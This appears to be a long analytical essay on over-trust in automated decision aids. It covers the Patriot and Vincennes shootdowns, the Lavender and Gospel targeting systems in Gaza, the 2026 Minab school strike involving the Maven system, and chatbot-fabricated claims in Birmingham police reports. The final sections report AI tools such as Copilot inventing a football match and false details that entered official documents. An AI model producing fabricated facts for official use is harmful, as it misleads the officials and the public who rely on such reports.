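They conclude that doctrine and training helped cause the Patriot shootdowns by making crews favour the computer's judgement. They also conclude that the Navy's preference for human judgement did not prevent a disaster, because people under extreme stress can misread a system that is working properly.

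The first conclusion is well supported, since the British board and Hawley both criticised the training. The contrast with the Navy is less well supported, because the quoted Navy manual dates from 1991 and can't show what the Vincennes crew had learned by 1988. The systems also differed, since Aegis crews could switch on automatic functions separately, while Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing.

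The manual warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and tells crews to send aircraft to look at a silent contact. But if time is short, crews "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor following that rule could also have shot down the Tornado.

### Why "trust the machine less" is not enough

The crew that shot down the Tornado might not have fired if they had doubted their system more. The crew of the Vincennes, however, needed to believe the altitude data on their screens. Advice to trust machines less would not have helped them, and might have made them rely even more on what they expected to see.

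Distrust can also leave people undefended. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force barred batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this in effect took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. By luck, no more missiles came, so the restriction did no harm. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017. He also warns that a crew that insisted on controlling every step could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack.

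Crews need to know which output to doubt and have a quick way to check it. A Patriot crew with a direct link to headquarters could have asked whether a friendly aircraft was returning. On the Vincennes, an arrow next to the altitude would have shown that the airliner was climbing, and an alert could have shown that its track number had changed. These changes would have made checking easier and helped a trusting crew as much as a suspicious one.

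The Army changed its training after 2003. Crews now practise on cases like the two shootdowns and learn how to question the computer's classification. But by Hawley's account, training was hardly any longer by 2017, and soldiers still left the job before they were fully proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews were still making the same kinds of mistake, especially when events departed from the script.

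## Lists of suspected fighters generated by software in Gaza

In the first weeks of the Gaza war, Israeli intelligence officers had to judge tens of thousands of names that reportedly came from Lavender, a statistical classifier that scored people by how closely they resembled known militants. One officer says he spent about 20 seconds on each name. The Israeli military says that Lavender is only a database and that analysts examine every target independently.

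### What +972 Magazine reported

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with its partner site Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war. The officers said Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Developers supplied data on known members, and the software looked for the same features in everyone else.

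A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of features that software could use to identify suspected militants, though it does not name Lavender. They include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. In a war, people also change phones and move house for innocent reasons.

Turning scores into a list requires a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a potential target. According to the officers, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of these people about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender had correctly identified 90% as affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the reasons for each name.

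A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said the system produced 37,000 potential targets "at its peak" and that the number changed all the time. *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* (McKernan and Davies, 2024) also reported 37,000 "at one stage". An article from the Lieber Institute at West Point later presented this peak as a minimum, "at least 37,000".

B. described the human approval step for junior militants. He spent about 20 seconds on each name, making sure that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. Listening to a voice was enough for this, but it didn't establish whether the man was a militant. The check could catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his son or brother, which B. said was behind most of Lavender's mistakes. It also couldn't rule out a policeman, a civil defence worker or a man with the same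 name and nickname as a militant, all of whom the officers said Lavender sometimes flagged.

If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list wrongly included 3,700 people. With a sample of 300, sampling error alone means the true figure could be between about 2,400 and 5,000. These figures are not death counts, because the army did not strike everyone on the list and its strikes on homes also killed relatives and neighbours. Two of the officers said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

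It is also unclear what counted as an error. The sample measured affiliation with Hamas, but the magazine also describes the 10% as people outside Hamas's military wing. Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force, so an "affiliated" person could be a clerk. A source who worked with Lavender's developers said they had included civil defence workers in the training data as Hamas operatives. If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result.

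### What happens when the threshold moves

B. said that on days when the officers ran short of targets, they attacked at a lower threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the list longer but less accurate. People with the highest scores most closely resemble known militants, and if the scores are at all informative, a smaller share of the people with lower scores are fighters. The figures in this table are invented.

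| Lowest score on the list | Names added at this step | Wrong names among those added | Names on the whole list | Wrong names on the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 10,000 | 500 (5%) |
| 80 | 10,000 | 1,500 (15%) | 20,000 | 2,000 (10%) |
| 70 | 17,000 | 6,800 (40%) | 37,000 | 8,800 (24%) |

Suppose officers check a sample when the threshold is 80 and correctly find that 90% of the names are right. Commanders then lower the threshold to 70 and keep quoting the 90% figure. They expect the longer list to have 3,700 wrong names, but it has 8,800.

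The next day's strikes may be even worse. If the army has already attacked everyone it could find above 80, the new targets all come from the bottom row, where 40% of the names are wrong. This happens when officers lower the threshold because they have run out of targets.

Raising the threshold to 90 cuts the errors to 5% but leaves out 18,700 real fighters whom the longest list would have included. No setting avoids both problems, so somebody has to decide how many wrongly listed people to accept for each fighter found. In the bottom row, two people are wrongly listed for every three fighters found.

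The number of fighters also limits how accurate a list can be. If Gaza had 30,000 fighters, a list of 37,000 people would include at least 7,000 who were not fighters, however good the software was. This limit changes with the definition of a fighter. B. said that when the army defined Hamas operatives more broadly, the machine began listing civil defence staff and police officers.

An accuracy figure applies only to the threshold and definition that the checkers used. +972 Magazine does not report what threshold applied when officers drew their sample, so multiplying its 10% error rate by the peak of 37,000 people listed may combine figures from two different lists. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, writes that Lavender made errors "as much as 10% of the time", but the threshold changed, so the error rate could have been higher at other times.

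Lavender's developers could not easily have worked out its error rate from their training data either. Human Rights Watch (2024) studied a 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of AI described a tool "for finding new terrorists". The organisation believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers label known militants and leave everyone else unlabelled. The unlabelled group includes both civilians and unidentified fighters, so when the software flags someone in it, developers can't tell from the data whether the flag is wrong. Somebody has to investigate the person, which is why the hand-checked sample mattered so much.

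### The military's denial

The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) prints the first full statement, in which the military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. The military said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm from each attack. It also denied having any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

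The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) published a longer account that June and last updated it in October 2026. It says that an analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It also says that nobody may identify a person as a target solely because he is in Lavender, and that Lavender and a related system, Gospel, make analysis more precise and less prone to error.

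Most of the military's account describes what the rules require, whereas the officers described what they did, so parts of both could be true. The military's denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with the evidence. In a 2023 lecture quoted by +972 Magazine, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre said of a system for detecting "dangerous people": "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He added that people make the final decisions. The military could reconcile its denial with his remarks by showing that he was describing a different tool, which it no longer used in this war, but its statements don't mention him.

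### Gospel

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other structures as targets instead of people. According to Human Rights Watch, which relied on press reports, these include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and civilian "power targets" that the army attacks to shock the population into pressuring Hamas.

The fullest description is in *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation that draws on interviews with more than a dozen people. Gospel combines estimates from hundreds of algorithms, some of which search satellite pictures for signs of digging. A former military leader said it did a week's work in 30 minutes. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had once found 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. By 2 November 2023, the military had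 announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, or about 440 a day since the war began.

*Examining the use of "The Gospel" System*, by the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, reports the army's February 2024 reply to the association's freedom of information request. The army said that Gospel shows the analyst the information behind each recommendation, that a person then examines the intelligence independently, and that at least one other party reviews the decision. If that is how it works, Gospel gives analysts the reason for a flag, which the Dutch caseworkers lacked. But analysts have little time to read those reasons when there are 440 targets a day.

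### Whether operators deferred or commanders chose the risk

The most obvious explanation for the 20-second check is automation bias, with officers approving names because a computer had produced them. Another possible explanation is that commanders knew roughly how often the list was wrong, accepted that error rate and told officers not to spend time on checks.

Kahn and colleagues accept the second reading in a footnote to their West Point paper. They write that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. They cite only the Washington Post's investigation, which supports the claim about confidence levels better than the claim about decision time.

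The Post reported that commanders loosened the rules. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction by Lavender. When the war began, they needed only one. Vetting a target took from three minutes to five hours. But one person told the newspaper that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, as B. had said. A soldier said that in some cases poorly trained troops had attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. In those cases, operators may well have deferred to the software.

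Much of the evidence against the commanders comes from +972 Magazine's own sources, who describe an order to adopt the lists, a threshold that changed with the demand for targets, and superiors who shouted for more. One officer defended the practice, saying that checking a junior militant was not worth the manpower, so the army accepted the machine's margin of error. In +972 Magazine's later coverage, experts in law and AI warfare likewise attributed the killing to human decisions.

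The demand for so many targets so quickly ruled out thorough checks, whatever the officers thought of the software. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre. If all of them had spent eight hours a day vetting the 37,000 names, they would have needed about 77 days at five hours a name, less than a day at three minutes, and about 40 minutes at 20 seconds.

Still, B. seems to have trusted the system. He said that officers checked more at first and stopped when its results kept proving correct, much as people in Bailey and Scerbo's experiments monitored a system less when it was reliable. He also said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

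Commanders can over-trust a system too. A commander does so if he lowers the threshold and still believes that one name in ten is wrong, even if every officer below him follows orders exactly. If he knows that one name in ten is wrong and orders the strikes anyway, he has accepted the deaths of people who should not be on the list, which is open to moral and legal objection but is not over-trust. The Post gives some reason to suspect over-trust by commanders. Reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, and one former senior official doubted that even the people who wrote them always knew.

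### Records that could settle it

| Record | If operators deferred | If commanders chose the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Orders on how to review a name | They demand a real check of the intelligence | They allow a token check for junior targets |
| Logs of each review | Officers had time to open the intelligence and seldom did | Officers had no time, or had orders not to bother |
| Names rejected when the rule fell from two sources to one | Few before the change and few after it | More before the change than after it |

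To find out whether commanders over-trusted the system, an investigator would also need each day's threshold, the results of the hand-checked sample broken down by score, and any later samples. Checking who the dead were would show how often the list had been wrong.

The military has published none of this. Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission, according to the Post, which is one reason the witnesses are anonymous. Human Rights Watch could not establish when or where the army used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the press reports unless the military opens its systems to inspection. In April 2024, the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) asked the attorney general for an independent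 investigation.

### What 2025 and 2026 added

Later work has added testimony and legal argument, but no better figures. The documentary *Naza*, in which Israeli soldiers describe the army's methods, won a special jury prize in Venice in September 2026, according to the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*. The interview is with Taylor Kate Woodcock, a legal researcher, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, who argued in a paper that June that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of international law. They describe the same scores and threshold as +972 Magazine did, but Rehak says their knowledge of the data comes from journalists, so their account doesn't independently confirm the magazine's.

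TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a report by Turkey's state broadcaster whose headline calls the Israeli army genocidal, describes a newer investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call. The investigation alleges that the military recorded as a terrorist everyone killed after the algorithm had flagged them. If so, the records would make Lavender look almost perfectly accurate whatever its real error rate, and no later audit of those records could find its mistakes. TRT Haber also reports that two days into the war, when the chief of staff said the army had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. That would support the view that the pressure came from the top, though the account is second-hand and from a hostile outlet. By August 2026, TRT Haber reports, the military had examined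 only about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of strikes.

The systems appear to have stayed in use. Ynet's *The first AI war?* cites foreign reports that Israel used both Gospel and Lavender in the 2026 war with Iran, in which American forces used their own targeting system, Maven. The Israeli military's account of its tools, updated in October 2026, still gives no threshold, list length or error rate.

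## The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, American missiles destroyed an elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful of Iran's armed forces, and the main American targeting database still listed it as part of that base. This error was in the data before anyone fed it into the Maven Smart System, the AI-assisted software that American planners used, whereas the argument over Lavender was about how often its own scores were wrong.

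The most detailed account comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which also ran as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who asked not to be named, told Bloomberg what it had found. The Pentagon has not released the inquiry's report, so outsiders can't check how fairly or completely the officials summarised it.

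### The toll

Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175. Iranian officials gave the highest figure, The New York Times (2026) reported in March, while Iranian state media used 168. In April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the official total to 156, counting 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. Its upper estimate is 168 dead, with 95 to 111 injured, according to AP (2026). The American outlet Drop Site News interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers and counted at least 156 dead, 120 of them children, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

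The true death toll is probably between 156 and 168. Iran's government used the deaths for propaganda and had a motive to exaggerate their number, but its own prosecutor revised the total downwards, and Airwars found independent sources for 152 of the 156 names he gave.

Bloomberg reported that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. AP could not verify how many missiles hit the school, but its analysis of satellite images showed that the attack struck at least five buildings in the compound. IRGC officers still worked at the base next door, and some of their children went to the school. The base was a real military target, but the planners were wrong about where it ended. After hearing that bombs were falling on Tehran, teachers had started phoning parents to collect their children, but many families had not yet arrived when the missiles hit.

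### A school listed as a base

A wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). According to Bloomberg, the walls and separate entrances were finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and a label on Google Maps, according to *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, a Slovenian summary of Bloomberg's findings.

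None of this changed the school's entry in the database. Analysts had added the compound well over ten years before the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which relays CNN's reporting. The New York Times reported, according to MEAWW's *US missile hit Iranian elementary school due to outdated intelligence*, that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps to identify targets, had coded the building as military and passed that code to US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack.

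At least one American analyst had noticed the changes by 2019. Bloomberg reports that the analyst logged remarks about them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. A US official went further, telling AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school but that the discovery did not spread far enough between agencies. A remark about new walls would only have given a planner a reason to look again, while identifying the building as a school would have been a reason to take it off the target list. A source also told CNN that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes, though this may be another description of the same episode.

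The New York Times reported in June that targeting staff had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. But images of that age would date from about 2019, when the walls had been up for at least two years and the football pitch for at least one. Either the images were older than reported, or the school was visible in them and nobody recognised it.

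### What Maven does

Palantir, an American software company, makes the Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data, such as satellite images and surveillance reports, into a single picture that commanders can use to plan and coordinate an operation. In what the military calls the "kill chain", the steps that lead to a strike, Maven comes between the incoming intelligence and the later human reviews. According to an explainer in The New Indian Express, the Washington Post reported in March that the military was also using Maven to generate targets in Iran and rank them by priority.

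Maven works with Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic. Newser, summarising the New York Times, describes the American version of Maven as partly powered by Claude, and Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* describes the two as coupled. Neither description shows whether Claude was used on the Minab target, or how. Nothing reported about Minab suggests that Claude fabricated information, as language models are known to do. The false statement that the building belonged to the IRGC was in the military's own records before any language model could have read it.

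A planner who reads an old paper file can see that it is old, but once software has merged that file with this morning's surveillance, both may look equally recent. Whether anyone notices the difference depends largely on whether the screen shows the age of each item and whether anyone has a reason to look. The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver showed that it had lost its signal, but in letters so small that the officers missed them for a day and a half.

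### More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours

The Trump administration wanted an opening attack that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before, so staff had only days to assess and approve the targets, according to The New Indian Express. Hundreds of new locations had been added to the lists of potential targets in the preceding weeks, according to Newswav.

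In past conflicts, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how they served an operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this work in several minutes with Maven, people involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg. A statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) claimed an even larger time saving for AI tools in general, from hours or days to seconds.

The deadline does not fully explain why nobody spotted the school. If comparing a target's coordinates with a recent satellite image or a public map takes five minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours, which ten people could finish in one long day. Even at an hour per target, 50 people would need only two and a half working days. Centcom may not have had 50 people to spare, but it had enough to prepare the largest opening attack in years, so the lack of a check was partly a matter of priorities.

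Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm, cutting several teams by roughly 90% to fewer than 20 people in all. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. Officials involved in the inquiry said no one on the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of these cuts and partly because commanders decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not required. The officials could not say whether a review would have saved the school. A reviewer who mapped the civilian surroundings of the base would have had a good chance of finding a school less than 100 yards away, unless they relied on the same outdated database.

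Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all took part in reviewing the target, and confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout, according to The New Indian Express. Several reviews give much less protection when they all start from the same record. If five reviewers each have an even chance of noticing a wrong label and examine the site independently, the mistake gets past all five about 3% of the time. If they all rely on the same evidence, so that either all of them notice or none does, it gets past them half the time.

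### What staff expected Maven to notice

The officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the intelligence on a potential target. It isn't clear why they expected this. The officials also said that some staff had relied too much on Maven's AI.

If the account is right, these staff made an error of omission. Maven gave no warning about the school, and they took that as a sign that the record was sound. The officers of the Royal Majesty made a similar error when their autopilot's alarm stayed silent, but that alarm was supposed to sound when the position was wrong. The Centcom staff seem to have relied on a check for old data that Maven did not have. Experience could not easily have corrected them, because someone who believes that software checks for old data, and never sees a warning, may conclude that the data are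 up to date.

This failure differs from most that experimenters have studied. In the experiments with puzzles and aircraft, people knew what question the adviser was answering but trusted its answers too much. The Centcom staff misunderstood which task the software was performing. A planner could have had the right amount of trust in Maven's ability to merge and rank records and still have been wrong about Minab, because neither task involves checking whether a record still describes a building correctly.

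A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but added that people who use tools like Maven often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract.

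The company's statement and the reported finding can both be true, because the statement is about what Palantir had agreed to provide and the finding is about what users believed they had. Palantir has an interest in keeping the discussion to the contract. Some of its employees, including former senior officers, work in Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running, so people who knew what Maven did not check were probably in the same building as people who thought it checked those things. An investigator would need the training materials, the sales presentations and the messages between these employees and Centcom's planners to find out how the misunderstanding arose.

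### Three claims about the AI

News reports have often conflated three claims about AI's role in the strike. NDTV, for example, wrote that the Pentagon knew its overreliance on AI was behind the tragedy. But the officials Bloomberg cited listed overreliance as one of several causes, with outdated intelligence, haste and the cuts to civilian-harm teams.

Nobody has established that AI chose the school. The site was listed in the database as an IRGC facility long before the war. It went into Maven with other potential targets and was among those recommended for the first day. Maven may well have helped to rank it, since the military was using the software to set priorities. But Bloomberg's account does not make clear how much the software and the staff each contributed to that recommendation, and a person with the same record might have ranked the site just as high. Admiral Brad Cooper, who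 heads Centcom, said that humans kept the final decision on what to attack and when.

The claim that AI sped up approval is well supported, because it comes from people involved in the inquiry and matches what the military has said about its AI tools. Bloomberg's comparison of hours with minutes covers preparing lists and assessing how targets fit the plan, not the time a lawyer or commander spent on each target. But faster preparation let the military send far more targets to those reviewers before the deadline. Newser reported that in March, when American forces had already struck more than 5,500 targets, current and former defence officials warned that the pace could become too fast for analysts to keep information current.

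The evidence that staff assumed AI had checked the data is weaker. It comes from anonymous officials who spoke to one news organisation. They said "some" personnel made this assumption, but did not indicate how many or whether any of them handled the Minab file. If the few people who assessed the school did not assume this, over-trust in Maven did not cause the school's destruction, even if it was common elsewhere in the headquarters.

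### Old data and the people who kept it

Other officials, most of them also anonymous, barely mention AI. One source told CNN that "it was obviously old info" and that officials had known within days how the mistake had happened. Analysts had not finished updating their information before the strikes began. A former Pentagon official told AP that the bombing was a natural result of the cuts to civilian-harm staff and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

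Congress ordered the creation of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2022. One of its tasks was to update the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals, mosques and other protected places. Wes Bryant, who joined the center in 2024 as a branch chief, told AP on the record that it was well known in his time that the lists were out of date, and that Hegseth's cuts stopped the work of updating them.

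These officials have a strong argument. The wrong label was older than the military's heavy use of Maven, and the analyst's note had not led to a correction in nearly seven years, even though there was no rush to strike Minab during that time. The United States had also bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 after a similar failure to update its records, without any modern AI. Bryant's account suggests that even a fully staffed office might not have protected the school, because the no-strike list was already out of date before the cuts.

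Old data explains why the label was wrong, but not why nobody corrected it. Any large database contains some outdated entries, and reviewers exist partly to catch them. In March, officials told the New York Times that nobody yet knew why staff had not double-checked the information. Staff may have believed that Maven was already doing so, or they may have lacked the time or people. If both were true, they would have reinforced each other, since staff with too little time to check everything will naturally skip whatever they think a computer has covered.

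### Negligence or recklessness

In September 2026, the United Nations' Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the attack and that it was a war crime. According to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the mission found that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian and found no evidence that anyone used it for military purposes. It classed the strike as an indiscriminate attack and said that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target was more than negligence. In its view, the United States knew of a substantial risk that it would hit a civilian building and was reckless about it.

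The mission is unlikely to have been trying to please Tehran, since it also found that Iran's government had committed crimes against humanity, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). But it is not a court, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report. Asked about the strike, a senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians, which does not address a charge of recklessness.

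The mission's conclusion of recklessness and the explanation of over-trust can both be true, but of different people. A reckless person knows about a risk and takes it anyway, while a planner who believes that Maven has checked the data doesn't see the risk. Somebody who knows that some of 1,000 labels are out of date, but not which ones, is aware of a substantial risk of hitting the wrong building. If senior commanders knew that analysts had not finished updating the intelligence and still ordered the attack, recklessness describes them better than over-trust does. The junior staff below them may have trusted the system. The same question arose about the officers who approved Lavender's names and the commanders who set its threshold.

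According to Reuters, the mission also found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without verifying it properly. Bloomberg's account gives a different reason for the strike, the old label. If both are right, someone was paying attention to the site shortly before the attack and still did not learn that it was a school, so the database's age would be a much weaker excuse.

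### The checks Palantir added

After the strike, Palantir built new functions into Maven. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that these functions recheck the underlying intelligence, look for anything that would rule out a target, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies.

Maven now does roughly what some staff had reportedly assumed it already did. Palantir's addition of these functions suggests that the software had lacked them, or at least had not performed them well. It does not prove that Palantir was at fault, because a company can improve a product without having promised the improvement earlier.

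One anonymous person's remark is not enough to judge how well the new checks work. A useful assessment would include the share of outdated records they catch and the number of false alarms they raise, since staff soon learn to dismiss warnings that are usually wrong. The checks would have exposed the error at Minab only if Maven had access to something that contradicted the label, such as a recent image it could interpret or the analyst's note from 2019.

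The checks could also make staff less careful. If Centcom's staff used to catch most outdated records themselves and now leave this to Maven, more of them could get through than before, as can happen whenever a machine becomes more accurate. But even imperfect checks would help a great deal if staff had hardly looked for such records. The effect also depends heavily on whether anyone has told staff what the software can still miss.

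### The unreleased inquiry

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg, and a preliminary review reached that conclusion by early March. The Pentagon then gave the inquiry to a general from outside Centcom. Members of Congress said he submitted a first version of his report in April and that Centcom had kept it since, according to CNN's reporting in Egypt Independent. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained its actions in less than a month.

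President Trump first suggested that Iran itself had hit the school. In late June he said he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think "it was us." In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that they planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, another Bloomberg story, carried by The Straits Times. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing.

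The Pentagon does not appear to have published the report since the elections in early November. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would oblige it to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks to force its release. Under the House version, the Pentagon could easily delay the deadline by calling the investigation unfinished. Congress may soon have a stronger tool in subpoenas, because Democrats won both chambers in the midterms. They are preparing investigations of Hegseth's time at the Pentagon, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Wakes Up to a Nightmare After Election Disaster*.

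## Official reports written with chatbots, from a football ban to a Chinese ship

The false label at Minab came from old records, but chatbots can also generate false statements. In October 2025 police in Birmingham, England, gave a safety committee a paper that mentioned a football match that never took place. The following spring, according to CNN, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst had wrongly reported that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Both errors came from chatbots, and most of the people who relied on the reports seem not to have known that anyone had used one.

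### How a chatbot's answer becomes an official finding

The two cases followed much the same course:

1. An official asks a chatbot a question in the course of ordinary work.
2. The chatbot returns a false claim, either fabricated or wrongly inferred from real material.
3. The official puts the claim into a standard document, such as a risk assessment or an intelligence report, without noting where it came from.
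4. Colleagues and superiors trust the document as they trust others of its kind. They act on it or copy the claim into documents of their own.

Intelligence officers call the record of where a claim came from its provenance. A careful author includes it in a report, for instance by writing that a claim rests on one intercepted phone call. If the author doesn't disclose that a claim came from a chatbot, readers won't know to check it.

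An intelligence report in the standard format used to suggest that a competent person had looked at the material, because writing one took hours and the people who could do it had usually been trained. A chatbot can now put any claim into the same format in seconds. Readers who have trusted the format for years have no reason to stop unless someone tells them that this has changed.

Losing track of which reports chatbots wrote also makes checking less effective. In an invented example, an office receives 1,000 reports. People wrote 900 of them, of which 9 (1%) are wrong, and chatbots wrote the other 100, of which 10 (10%) are wrong. If the office has time to check 100 reports and the chatbots' reports are labelled, it can check those and find 10 of the 19 wrong ones. Without labels, it has to pick 100 at random and finds about two on average.

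Participants in the experiments with puzzles and aircraft always knew whether their advice was supposed to come from a machine, but the readers of these reports over-trusted a chatbot while believing that they were trusting a colleague. Teaching these readers to be wary of AI would have done little good, since nothing they saw looked like AI.

### The match that never took place

The Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv were due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The police, the council and other bodies in Birmingham advise on safety at sports grounds through a safety advisory group. On 16 October, after a recommendation by West Midlands Police, the group advised Aston Villa to give the visiting supporters no tickets. After an outcry, the group met again on 24 October to reconsider. For that meeting the police wrote a paper setting out their evidence, in which they said Maccabi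 had last played in Britain against West Ham United on 9 November 2023.

There was no such match. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) listed it first among eight inaccuracies in the paper. Cooke was then the chief inspector of constabulary, who inspects police forces in England and Wales. The force's chief constable, Craig Guildford, told him that nobody had used AI to prepare the paper. Another interviewee told the inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI tool, and called it "an AI hallucination", a common term for output that an AI has made up.

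Anyone could have checked this claim in a minute against either club's list of past matches. The force had staff whose job was to validate such material, but Cooke found that some of the paper's contents had never passed through the force's intelligence structure, and that the officer responsible for intelligence on the match had no part in preparing the paper.

### What the false claims contributed to the ban

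The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because it first appeared eight days later. Other false claims came earlier. The fullest account of these is the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of a parliamentary inquiry. Together with Cooke's letter it gives this sequence:

| Date in 2025 | What happened | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | Police brief the group orally | Nothing serious |
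| 8 October | The officer in overall command asks the group to review whether away supporters should attend | None reported |
| 10 October | The same officer sends a letter explaining why the police want no away supporters | Several about violence in Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search |
| 16 October | Police brief the group again, and it decides on the ban | The briefing repeats none of those in the letter |
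| 24 October | The group reconsiders, using the written paper | Those in the letter, further ones and the invented match |

The claims about Amsterdam mattered much more than the invented match. Maccabi had played Ajax there in November 2024, and there was serious disorder. The police treated their assessment of those events as the "tipping point" for recommending a ban. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also began with a query to Copilot.

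The committee did not list which ones, so it is not fully clear which errors came from the machine and which from the officers. The police wrote that Maccabi supporters had thrown innocent people into the river. Dutch police told the inspectors of one person thrown into a canal, a Maccabi supporter. The paper also put the number of Dutch officers deployed at 5,000. The Dutch said they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. Guildford later described the 5,000 as a "professional assumption", so that error appears to have been made by a person.

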